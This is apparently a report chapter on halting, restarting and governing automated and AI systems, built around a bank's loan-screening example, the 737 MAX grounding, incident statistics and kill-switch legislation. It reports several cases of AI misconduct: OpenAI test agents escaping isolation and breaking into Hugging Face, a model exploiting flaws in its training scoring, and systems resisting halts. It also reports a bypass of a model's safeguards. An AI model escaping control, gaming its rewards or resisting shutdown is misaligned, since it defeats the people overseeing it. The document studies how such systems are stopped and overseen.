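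People seem to become more careful after they see a system fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained people on a system that diagnosed faults in a simulated plant. Those who saw it give wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although some people still followed a wrong diagnosis.

Each safe landing from an unstable approach gives a pilot some evidence that the rule against it is too strict. Blajev and Curtis warn that crews and managers come to accept such landings as normal. They recommend that airlines set targets for compliance and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. Managers may need persuading. Only 164 people completed the project's survey for managers, out of 880 visits to the website, and Blajev and Curtis take the low response as a sign of disengagement.

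The clerk who stops the loan system should hear within a day what the engineers found. If a fault is present at only 1 check in 1,000, more than half of the stops under the written trigger will be needless, even if every clerk follows it perfectly. A clerk who isn't told this might conclude her judgment is poor and wait longer next time. Her manager should therefore tell her both whether there was a fault and whether she followed the rule.

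### Halting automatically at a measured threshold

A counter that can alert the clerk to stop the system can also stop it automatically. An automatic halt at 45 rejections removes the five minutes she spends deciding in the original example, so 10 fewer applicants are wrongly rejected. It also works when she is tired, distracted or afraid of blame. The bank should use an automatic halt for loan decisions, because a needless halt there mostly causes delay.

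Aviation has mostly used automation to warn the crew and left the decision to them. Blajev and Curtis think automatic alerts for unstable approaches could be the single most effective way to improve go-around decisions. An alert does not depend on a junior pilot's willingness to challenge a captain, and it can repeat until the crew corrects the problem. An alert would suit the bank's card-fraud software better than an automatic halt, because halting that software by mistake is dangerous.

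Hospitals have combined automatic measurement with human judgment. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) describes software that scored patients' risk of deteriorating at 19 Californian hospitals. Nurses at a remote centre reviewed its alerts and contacted the ward when they thought a patient needed attention, so the ward staff did not have to notice the danger first. Patients who reached the alert threshold were about 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients whose wards received no alert. The hospitals introduced the system at different times and not at random, so other improvements may account for part of the difference.

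An automatic halt misses the same faults as the written trigger, and may make them more dangerous. A clerk who knows that the system stops itself at 45 may take a count of 36 as proof that nothing is wrong, just as the people in the flight simulation missed events when their aid gave no warning. The bank should tell clerks which faults the counter cannot detect, and have them keep checking a sample of files for those faults.

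## Restarting the system, working without it, and testing the stop

When the clerk halts the loan-screening system, it may already have wrongly rejected dozens of people, and 10 more applicants join the queue every minute. The bank has to help both groups while its engineers look for the cause of the fault. Rules on AI offer little guidance. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and other instruments on AI governance and found none that fully explains what an organisation must preserve after a stop or when the system may run again.

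### Whom to tell and what to keep

The stop button can send the first notices itself. Other people have to wait until somebody knows more.

| When | Whom the bank tells | Why |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The shift manager, the engineer on call, the other clerks and staff who run connected systems | They must confirm the halt, look for the fault and start the fallback |
| At once | Applicants in the queue | Otherwise they may apply again, or take silence for a rejection |
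| Within an hour | The software supplier | Its other customers may have the same fault |
| The same day | Compliance staff, who inform the authorities | The bank may have to report a risk or a serious incident |
| The same day | Everyone rejected while the fault may have been active | They may be about to accept a more expensive loan elsewhere |

The bank should contact the last group without waiting to learn which rejections were wrong. A short message saying that it is reviewing the decision is enough to make some of them hold off.

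Evidence can disappear within hours. Servers overwrite temporary records, credit agencies update their files, and a supplier that hosts the model may replace it overnight. The bank should copy the following to a place where nobody can alter them:

- each application as the system received it, with the credit record it used;
- each score, decision and letter, with the time;
- the exact version of the model, the surrounding software and the settings, such as the score needed for approval;
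- every change to the system in the preceding weeks;
- the clerk's notes on what she saw.

The engineers need the old model version to reproduce the fault, because a newer one may behave differently on the same applications. If the supplier hosts the model, the contract should require the supplier to keep old versions.

### Finding and correcting the wrong decisions

In the original example, the fault ran for 46 minutes. In that time the system made 460 decisions and rejected 230 people, 92 of them wrongly. Nothing in the log marks those 92, so clerks have to check all 230 rejections. If a clerk needs 12 minutes per file, that takes 46 hours of work, and the same clerks also have to work through the queue.

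Engineers can shorten the search by running the 460 applications through the last version known to work correctly. Clerks then start with the files where the two versions disagree. They should still check the other rejections, because the older version may have part of the same fault. They should also check a sample of the approvals, because the faulty version may have approved people who cannot repay.

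Finding out when the fault began is harder. If the fault wrongly rejects 2 in 10 applicants, the bank can tell from the log roughly when it started. A fault that wrongly rejects 6 in 100 is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation, so the bank has to go back to the last change that could have caused it. If that change was three weeks ago and the system ran day and night, about 109,000 rejections are in doubt.

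Repairing a wrong rejection takes more than changing it to an approval. The bank should reopen each file without asking for a new application, and offer the terms available on the original date. It should correct its own records, notify anyone it told about the rejection, and compensate people for losses such as paying a higher interest rate elsewhere. It should also keep the wrong decisions out of the training data for its next model, so that the model doesn't learn to repeat them.

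### Who may restart the system

On American offshore rigs, anyone may stop work that creates an imminent danger, but only the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility may decide to restart it, under the federal rule reproduced in FindLaw's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?* That person must determine that the danger does not exist or has passed, and record the decision in writing as soon as practicable.

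Restarting a system takes more knowledge than stopping it. A clerk can justify a halt with a suspicion, but whoever restarts the system needs good reason to think the cause is gone, which usually requires information from engineers and the supplier. A mistaken restart also puts every new applicant at risk again. Suppose any of five clerks could restart the system, and each had an independent 10% chance of mistaking an unrepaired system for a repaired one. The chance that at least one would restart it by mistake would be 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

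Limiting who can restart the system makes it safer to let many people stop it. A clerk can stop it on a suspicion without having to judge whether a repair has worked, and an impatient colleague cannot undo her halt.

The drawback is that needless halts last longer. In the earlier calculation, a needless halt cost 200 euros a minute and lasted 50 minutes, so a clerk facing a 45-minute approval delay should stop the system once the chance of a fault reaches 10%. If the only person who can restart the system is asleep and a needless halt lasts eight hours, it costs 96,000 euros instead of 10,000, and the clerk's threshold rises to 52%. She would then have to wait for approval in many doubtful cases, even though the bank has given her the authority to stop the system.

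The bank can avoid this by having two routes to a restart. If engineers run an agreed set of tests and find nothing wrong, the shift manager may restart the system. If they find a fault, or cannot explain what the clerk saw, only a named executive may restart it. The shift manager and the executive both need deputies at night and on weekends.

### Sample restart conditions

*Resumption Criteria*, an undated page of compliance guidance, gives a typical checklist. Someone must identify the root cause, make any necessary correction, confirm that the current system passes all the validation tests, preserve the evidence and tell deployers that service will resume. A named person then authorises the restart in writing.

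This checklist doesn't suit a wrong stop, because a healthy system has no root cause to find. It also leaves out the people whom the fault has already harmed. The bank's version could read:

1. Engineers can reproduce and explain the fault, or have run the agreed tests and found none.
2. The repaired system correctly decides the applications from the faulty period.
3. It rejects none of 300 other applicants whom experienced clerks have approved.
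4. Staff have copied the evidence and listed everyone whose decision is in doubt.
5. The stop button works on the repaired version.
6. The person with restart authority has signed, and has told everyone who received notice of the halt.

The third condition can catch a fault that remains after a partial repair. A system that still wrongly rejected 1 good applicant in 100 would pass only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

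The bank should then bring the system back in stages, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. If the system first handles 1 application in 10, a remaining fault as large as the original would wrongly reject 12 people an hour instead of 120. If the bank instead ran the system at triple speed to clear the queue, the same fault would wrongly reject 360 an hour.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

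The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner shows the whole sequence from halt to restart, and the fault lay partly in automatic software. A function called MCAS could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. It relied on one sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

Before the first 737 MAX crash, an inadequate check had allowed the aircraft back into service. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew fought repeated nose-down commands, switched off the automatic trim and landed safely in Jakarta. According to the *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) by EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, maintenance staff flushed parts of the air-data system and ran a ground test, which the aircraft passed. But the sensor was still giving false readings, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea on its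 next flight, killing all 189 people on board.

Nine days later, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to counter the fault but left the aircraft in service. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. The dates below come mainly from EASA's report and the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020).

| Stage | Date | Who acted |
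|---|---|---|
| Halt | 11 to 13 March 2019 | China's regulator on the 11th, EASA on the 12th, Canada and the FAA on the 13th |
| Investigation | From October 2018 | Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators studied the crashes. A panel from ten aviation authorities reviewed the software's original certification and reported on 11 October 2019 |
| Fix | 2019 and 2020 | Boeing redesigned the software to use two flight computers at once, and the FAA finished testing how it handled failures on 13 August 2020 |
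| Validation | December 2019 to September 2020 | Airline crews tested the workload, the FAA and Boeing flew the certification test, and four regulators tried out the pilot training |
| Conditional return | 17 and 18 November 2020 | The FAA approved the design, and its head, Steve Dickson, lifted the ban the next day |
| Return in Europe | 27 January 2021 | EASA set its own conditions |

The FAA halted the Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 before anyone had established the cause of the crashes. Its order, printed in *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cited evidence from the wreckage and satellite tracking that pointed to "the possibility of a shared cause". Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights, which was the safe way to halt them. The FAA could still permit test flights without passengers, so the halt did not prevent engineers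 from testing a repair. The ban had no expiry date, and the FAA lifted it 20 months later.

In its review, EASA also looked for anything besides MCAS that could force the nose down, and found that damage to one bundle of wires could do so. It required Boeing's customers to separate the wiring before the aircraft returned to service. The bank's engineers should also ask what else could produce the same wrong rejections, because repairing one cause may leave another in place.

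The regulators let the aircraft return to service before every question was answered. The Ethiopian investigation was still open, but Wings Magazine reports that one of EASA's four conditions was that both accidents were "sufficiently understood". EASA also let Boeing finish some work after the return, but only on issues that EASA judged not to make the aircraft unsafe. For example, Boeing had 12 months to complete a study of how the cockpit's alerts affect pilots.

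After the FAA lifted the ban, airlines still had to meet several conditions before returning existing aircraft to commercial service. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required each airline to make the corrections before further flight, train its pilots and carry out maintenance. Each aircraft also had to make a test flight without passengers. The FAA notified other countries' regulators on the day it lifted the ban, in its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020).

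### Pressure to restart early

Boeing wanted the 737 Max back in service much earlier. In July 2019 it said approval was likely in the last quarter of the year, a date that supported its financial projections, according to Aviation Week's *FAA To Boeing*. By November it hoped the software would be approved in mid-December. The Air Current's *FAA pushes back on pressure to return Boeing 737 Max to service* reports that the president of the Southwest Airlines pilots' union wrote that month of "some concern" that Boeing's talk of halting production was a tactic to bring the date forward.

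In his testimony to Congress on 11 December, *The Boeing 737 MAX*, Dickson (2019) said that no calendar or schedule guided the plane's return to service and that the FAA was "not delegating anything to Boeing". The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing CEO chastised by FAA chief* (2019) reports that the FAA told lawmakers Boeing's schedule was unrealistic and that Dickson wanted to address the perception that some of Boeing's public statements were meant to force quicker action.

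Dickson's list of remaining steps included the certification flight, the evaluation of pilot training and the review of the final design. The FAA did not finish these three until the second half of 2020, so meeting Boeing's date would have meant skipping them. The long halt also hurt airlines and their passengers, and perhaps the regulators could have worked faster, but a company's need to restart by a certain date is not evidence that its repair works.

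At the bank, pressure may weaken the restart conditions without anyone openly dropping them. Suppose an executive promises customers that loan decisions will resume on Friday and, to finish in time, the engineers cut the test from 300 approved applicants to 50. A system that wrongly rejects 1 good applicant in 100 would then pass about 60% of the time instead of 5%. Someone could also reclassify an unfinished repair as work to do after the restart.

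The bank should therefore write its restart conditions before it needs them and give restart authority to someone whose pay does not depend on the number of loans. Anyone who waives a condition should have to give reasons in writing and get a second signature. The bank should not promise customers a restart date until the system has passed its tests.

### Deciding loans by hand

Most banks that automate a busy process cannot simply go back to doing it by hand. If 600 applications arrive each hour and a clerk can decide 5 in that time, the bank would need 120 clerks to keep up. Ten clerks could decide only 50, so the backlog would grow by 550 applicants for every hour of the halt.

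The fallback therefore has to put applicants with close deadlines first. If 1 applicant in 20 has a deadline within two days, that makes 30 urgent files an hour, which six clerks can handle. The other four clerks can review the decisions already in doubt. The remaining applicants wait, and the bank tells them roughly how long.

Clerks also need the credit records, the lending rules and permission to approve loans. If the system always fetched the credit records, the clerks may not have a password for the credit agency. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, uses "break-glass" for these manual procedures rather than for the stop. It warns against storing the instructions on servers that could fail along with the system, and against procedures that only one or two people know how to carry out.

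A fallback gets worse while the system runs well, because nobody uses it. If a fifth of a lender's clerks leave each year, only about a third of those who once decided loans by hand remain after five years (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and they are out of practice.

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, describes a firm that automated part of its accounting and later discontinued the software. The accountants' loss of skills became apparent only then, and it disrupted their daily work until they found ways to cope. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) explains that reliance on automation breeds complacency in both workers and organisations. Workers become less aware of what the software does, practise less and check its output less carefully. The accounting firm is a single case, so it does not show how common such skill loss is.

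Experiments suggest that judgment may suffer more than routine skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their manual control was mostly intact even if they seldom practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. A clerk may likewise remember how to fill in an approval but struggle to judge an applicant with an irregular income.

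Manual procedures can also overload well-trained people. EASA tested the 737 MAX procedure for unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator and confirmed that the workload was excessive. The revised procedure lets pilots switch off the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, when a faulty sensor has triggered it.

An untested fallback probably makes people slower to stop the system. A clerk who fears that urgent applicants will get no decisions may put the cost of a halt at 1,000 euros a minute instead of 200. A needless 50-minute halt then costs 50,000 euros, and her threshold with a 45-minute approval delay rises from 10% to 36%. A successful test of the fallback can correct her estimate. If the test fails, her reluctance is reasonable and the bank needs to repair the fallback.

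Hiding the system's decision from clerks on a sample of files guards against automation bias and preserves some of their skill. A sample of 1 application in 100 would be 6 files an hour, slightly more than one clerk can handle.

### Testing the whole procedure

A useful test begins with a sign of harm, not with an instruction to press the button. The organisers could insert invented applicants with excellent records and have the system reject them, without telling the clerks. No real applicant gets a wrong decision, and the log identifies the invented ones so that staff can remove them later. The test then has six parts:

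1. **Trigger.** The clerk has to notice the rejections for herself.
2. **Time to halt.** The organisers record separately how long noticing, deciding, obtaining any approval and taking effect each last.
3. **Remaining activity.** They submit another invented application after the halt, and watch for 15 minutes to confirm that no decision, letter or payment goes out from any copy of the system.
4. **Notification.** They record when each person answers, with one important contact deliberately unavailable.
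5. **Fallback.** Clerks decide real applications from the queue for an hour while new ones keep arriving.
6. **Restart.** Someone with restart authority has to apply the conditions and refuse if the evidence is incomplete.

An hour's halt delays 600 people and costs the bank about 12,000 euros, so the bank should avoid testing on days when many customers have deadlines. The organisers also need an agreed phrase that means "this is not a test" in case a real fault appears. They should practise halting the card-fraud software on a separate copy, because thieves could exploit a test on the live system.

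Cheaper tests leave out some of these parts:

| Test | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion around a table | Whether the steps and phone numbers are up to date | Whether the controls work |
| Halt in a maintenance window | Whether the system stops and restarts | Noticing, staff response and the fallback under load |
| Announced halt in working hours | Whether prepared staff can carry out the procedure | Whether anyone would notice a fault or answer the phone on an ordinary day |
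| Unannounced halt in working hours | How the whole procedure performs | Faults unlike the one the organisers invented |

The bank also learns little about finishing work in progress from a test in a maintenance window. If one application arrives every ten minutes at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and takes half a minute to process, the system has an average of 0.05 applications in progress, compared with 5 on a weekday. The test could easily pass without interrupting any decisions. Systems that depend on the loan software may be idle too, in which case the bank doesn't learn what happens to them when it stops.

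One full test a year leaves a long time for something to break unnoticed. If a hidden failure is equally likely to begin at any time, it lasts on average for half the interval between tests:

share of time broken ≈ failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2

A stop control that breaks once every four years on average will be broken about 12% of the time if it is tested yearly, 3% if tested quarterly, and 1% if tested monthly. EASA's conditions for the 737 MAX likewise included regular maintenance tasks to find "dormant failures" in the flight controls.

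People's skills fade between tests as well. In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, Anderson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned participants to practise resuscitation at different intervals. After a year, 58% of those who practised monthly performed excellently, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months and 15% who practised once a year. Only 26 people completed the monthly programme, so the exact figures are uncertain. Halting a loan system also takes less physical skill than resuscitation.

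AWS recommends discussions every quarter and full practice of the manual procedures twice a year outside the live system. The bank could add a monthly check of the button in a maintenance window, which costs little, and two halts a year in working hours. It could announce the first halt so that staff can learn the procedure, and leave the later ones unannounced.

The results should include the slowest halt as well as the average. If four tests take 9, 12, 16 and 48 minutes, the average of about 21 doesn't show that one halt took 48 minutes because the only person with the right password was at lunch. The bank should give a second person access and repeat the test within weeks, on another day when the first person is away.

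## Who has stopped AI systems so far, and who may be given the power

The bank can halt its own use of the loan-screening system, but not the copies its supplier runs for other banks. Stopping those takes someone with wider reach, such as the supplier, a regulator, a court or the company that hosts the software. Records of past incidents give a rough idea of how often each has acted.

### Stops in 1,213 incidents

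Perez took his 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Two language models from different developers classified each case separately, using definitions he had fixed beforehand. Where they disagreed, he applied preset rules, and he decided the cases involving agents or physical harm himself. He dropped 187 cases in which AI played only an incidental part, which left 1,213.

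In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing interrupted the system while it was doing harm. The other 241 ended as follows:

| What halted the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A company or other private organisation withdrew it | 76 | 32% |
| A government agency or executive order halted it | 58 | 24% |
| A court ordered a halt | 41 | 17% |
| A company that supplied its infrastructure cut it off | 34 | 14% |
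| A technical control stopped it in real time | 32 | 13% |

In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of launching it, after it began posting racist messages. California's vehicle regulator suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.

Technical controls, the closest match to a stop button, account for the fewest stops. They may still be useful, because a halt that comes early enough often leaves nothing to report. If the loan clerk stopped the system after five minutes, probably no journalist would hear of it. The breakdown also puts a clerk who halts a system and an executive who withdraws it in the same row, so it can't show whether operating staff stop systems sooner than managers do.

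Perez does not count a withdrawal as a stop if it follows a completed harm, but this rule is hard to apply. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian in 2018, but not a shopping mall's decision to take its security robots out of service days after one hit a small child. Perez reports that deciding the contested cases the other way would raise the share of cases without a stop from 80% to about 86%.

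### What was missing when nobody stopped the system

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had a way to halt the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but according to Perez, 506 cases lacked the legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. His example of missing authority is COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Critics documented its errors and racial skew for years, but neither the courts that heard challenges to it nor anyone else halted it.

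The balance depends heavily on the type of harm and on how independently the system acted:

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System that was not an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
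| System that assisted a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The last row is weaker evidence about office software than it looks, because only 6 of the 30 agents without a technical stop were software agents like the one that pays invoices. Of the others, 15 were vehicles and 8 were robots.

The count of 506 also depends on how Perez classified deepfakes and other fabricated media. He counted them as cases of missing authority because no law required anyone to remove the material across borders. He also recorded that software cannot reliably screen it out in advance, so another reader could classify many of these cases under technology instead.

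Systems that acted more independently were more likely to be halted. The share halted was 18% for systems that were not agents, 23% for those that assisted a human decision and 32% for agents. Perez can't tell whether people are warier of autonomous machines or the machines are more dangerous. Only two of the 1,213 systems resisted a halt. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

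### How far to trust the figures

The two language models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases, and on whether a stop had been feasible in 60%. Some of that agreement is luck. Since most cases involve no stop, two careless coders who usually answered "no stop" would often match. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

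Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 for the stop and 0.32 for its feasibility, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. These values imply chance agreement of about 63% and 41%. He also picked 24 difficult or important cases on which the models had agreed, rechecked them, and changed 5.

The main finding would hold despite errors on this scale, because at least 366 of the 972 cases would have to be wrong before stops made up half the total. The split between missing authority and missing technology is much less reliable, because it depends on the judgment about feasibility, on which the models agreed less, and Perez has no agreement figure for the split itself.

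A larger concern is that the database contains only reported incidents. Half of them date from 2024 or later, and public harms such as deepfakes get more attention than a bank's wrong rejections. The 80% therefore describes publicly known failures, not how often people fail to stop a faulty system at work.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Two events in 2026 show in more detail who noticed a danger, who could act and how long it took. In the first, the US government noticed the danger and Anthropic could shut the model down. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using the model. The order is unpublished, so Perez relies on Anthropic's statement and press reports. He cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

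The halt was quick but far broader than the order required, because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. The government was worried that a user could get around the models' safeguards, but it used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to a technology. Americans could presumably have got around the safeguards in the same way.

Restoring access took much longer than halting it. Anthropic trained a classifier, software that sorts requests, to block the demonstrated method, and the government validated the fix. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June, a few days before Fable 5 returned worldwide. No statute required these steps, but they resemble sensible conditions for a restart.

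Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An executive order on AI, signed a week before the directive, had not created such a process. In the same month, OpenAI protested but delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, even though its agreements with the government were voluntary.

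### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July, one company controlled the AI agents carrying out an attack, and a different company knew about the attack. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into computer systems, with some safeguards reduced. Perez reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages and reached the open internet, and that about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July.

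Hugging Face noticed the attack first, as OpenAI acknowledged in a statement on 21 July. Hugging Face could shut intruders out of its own systems without anyone's permission, but it could not halt the agents. OpenAI could, but it did not know the agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. If the agents had moved on to another company in the meantime, Hugging Face's defences would not have protected that company.

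| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | The US government, after someone demonstrated a way around the safeguards | Hugging Face's staff and automated tools |
| Who could act | Anthropic, which controlled both models | Hugging Face could block the intruders, and OpenAI could halt the agents |
| Who decided | The Commerce Department | Each company, for its own systems |
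| What took longest | The return, at 19 days | Tracing the source, a week after the attack ended |

Neither of the long waits happened because someone needed a manager's approval. OpenAI was slow to notice the problem, and even a staff member with full authority to stop the agents could not have used it without knowing they were loose. Perez adds that the agents could have been interrupted at the channel they used to communicate, which none of the laws and policies he surveyed covers.

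### What developers' own rules cover

The large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Anyone looking in them for the person who may halt a model in use will find very little. Perez reviewed four company documents:

| Document | Halting development or release | Halting a model already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | In two of three scenarios about competitors, Anthropic will delay both "as needed" | Silent |
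| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | The company withholds a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Silent |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | At the "Critical" level, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified strong enough safeguards | Silent |
| Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, version 2 (2022) | Not its main subject | Developers describe how to reverse an update or turn features off, and how long each takes |

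The first three documents contain no rule for halting a running model, so they do not specify which employee may do it. Microsoft's standard comes closer to such a rule by requiring that the people responsible for oversight can understand "when and how to override, intervene, or interrupt the system". But it assumes that a means of interruption exists and does not require developers to build one.

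A company may have an internal stop procedure that its public documents don't mention. Anthropic evidently had some way to withdraw two models in June. But customers and regulators can't check an unpublished procedure, and a bank that depends on a model can't find out whom to phone at night.

The frameworks give more attention to training runs, though companies have sometimes disclosed halts late. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed that in February it had rolled back the training of Mythos Preview after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in how its training was scored. It had also frozen some training environments in April. Perez notes that Anthropic disclosed neither action at the time, but he does not say who gave the orders.

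A commitment to halt development can also leave a company room to continue. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but development continued. OpenAI could argue that the full halt is not required until the level is confirmed. It would then be judging for itself whether the evidence is strong enough to make it stop, even though it wants to continue.

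### Laws and standards on halting a running system

Of the 40 laws, standards and policies that Perez surveyed, only seven contain a binding requirement to stop or to be able to stop. Most of these deal with a service or its use. California's AI Transparency Act, for instance, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-made. Three cover a system in operation: the EU AI Act, a South Korean law and a Vietnamese one.

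South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency require developers, suppliers or users to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Those asked must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function. An agency could therefore demand a shutdown from a company that has no quick way to carry it out, and lacking one might count as good cause.

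Perez doubts that the Korean power would work in a real emergency, because no particular institution is responsible for using it. Letting any agency act avoids waiting for one busy ministry, but each agency may assume that another is handling the matter. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister, after an investigation, order a company to end a violation. The new law's only provision on emergency shutdown is funding for research into how to do it.

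Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and tell the authorities. The authorities may also order a suspension, whether or not the company has failed to act.

American law has no equivalent. California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to report critical safety incidents, and to do so within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law lets the official who receives the report interrupt the model. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 recommends controls and audits but does not mention halting a system.

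Item MANAGE 2.4 of the voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for mechanisms to be "in place and applied" to supersede, disengage or deactivate AI systems whose performance is inconsistent with their intended use. It also asks that responsibilities for doing so be assigned and understood. A bank following the framework would have to name someone, but could choose either a manager or a clerk.

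### The AI Kill Switch Act

Members of Congress have proposed several bills to fill this gap. The most detailed is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US Congress, 2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would cover only companies that offer others access to an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year.

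Such a company would have to be able to stop the model answering requests, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate, and the Secretary must first determine that one of four things has happened:

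- somebody or something has sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system's unintended conduct has killed at least 10 people or done at least $100 million of damage;
- the system has hidden a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- people have lost control of the system, for example because it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

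The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would have no shutdown button and no direct access to the company's servers. The company would also have to preserve the model and its records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check its compliance.

This procedure could be slow. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. If officials learned of the danger only from that report, the order could come more than two weeks after the company knew. The Secretary would then have to consult two other departments, adding approval delay. The bill does not directly require the company to halt a dangerous model before an order arrives.

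The bill probably would not have covered either of the 2026 cases. A way around Fable 5's safeguards, with no harm shown, matches none of the four triggers. The intrusion at Hugging Face looks like a loss of control, but the bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. The sponsor's copy is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the drafters probably did not have this case in mind.

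Fines for disobeying an order could reach $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but only about 15% of the daily revenue of one with $50 billion. A very large developer might find it cheaper to pay the fine for a few days than to stop, although the Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene.

The bill has not become law. On 20 September, The Indian Express (2026) described it as stalled, and in early October Perez listed it among unenacted proposals.

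### Other proposals in the United States

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require developers of advanced AI to install a kill switch, but would let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The bill could still go through the ordinary process. Tom Kean Jr introduced a bill of the same name in the House on 24 September, McEachran reports.

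Kennedy's approach avoids giving the government a new power, and a developer usually understands its model better than an official does. But the developer loses money for every hour the model is off. The same incentive might lead a bank to count its own lost profit and ignore the applicants. Under Kennedy's bill, no outsider could order the halt.

McEachran also describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, which would have NIST write standards and guidance for controlling agents. The Act could help with the technical gap that Perez found, since the power to order a halt is of little use if nobody knows how to halt the agent.

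California has so far chosen to study AI kill switches. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order setting up a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide, The Indian Express reports. The panel must consider a kill switch as one option, but the order does not itself create one. In 2024, Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every copy or variant under their control. The bill would also have required them to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

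### Britain's refusal

British MPs have proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. It would let the government shut down data centres if an AI system posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar emergency powers and called them a "vital safety net", according to IT Pro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

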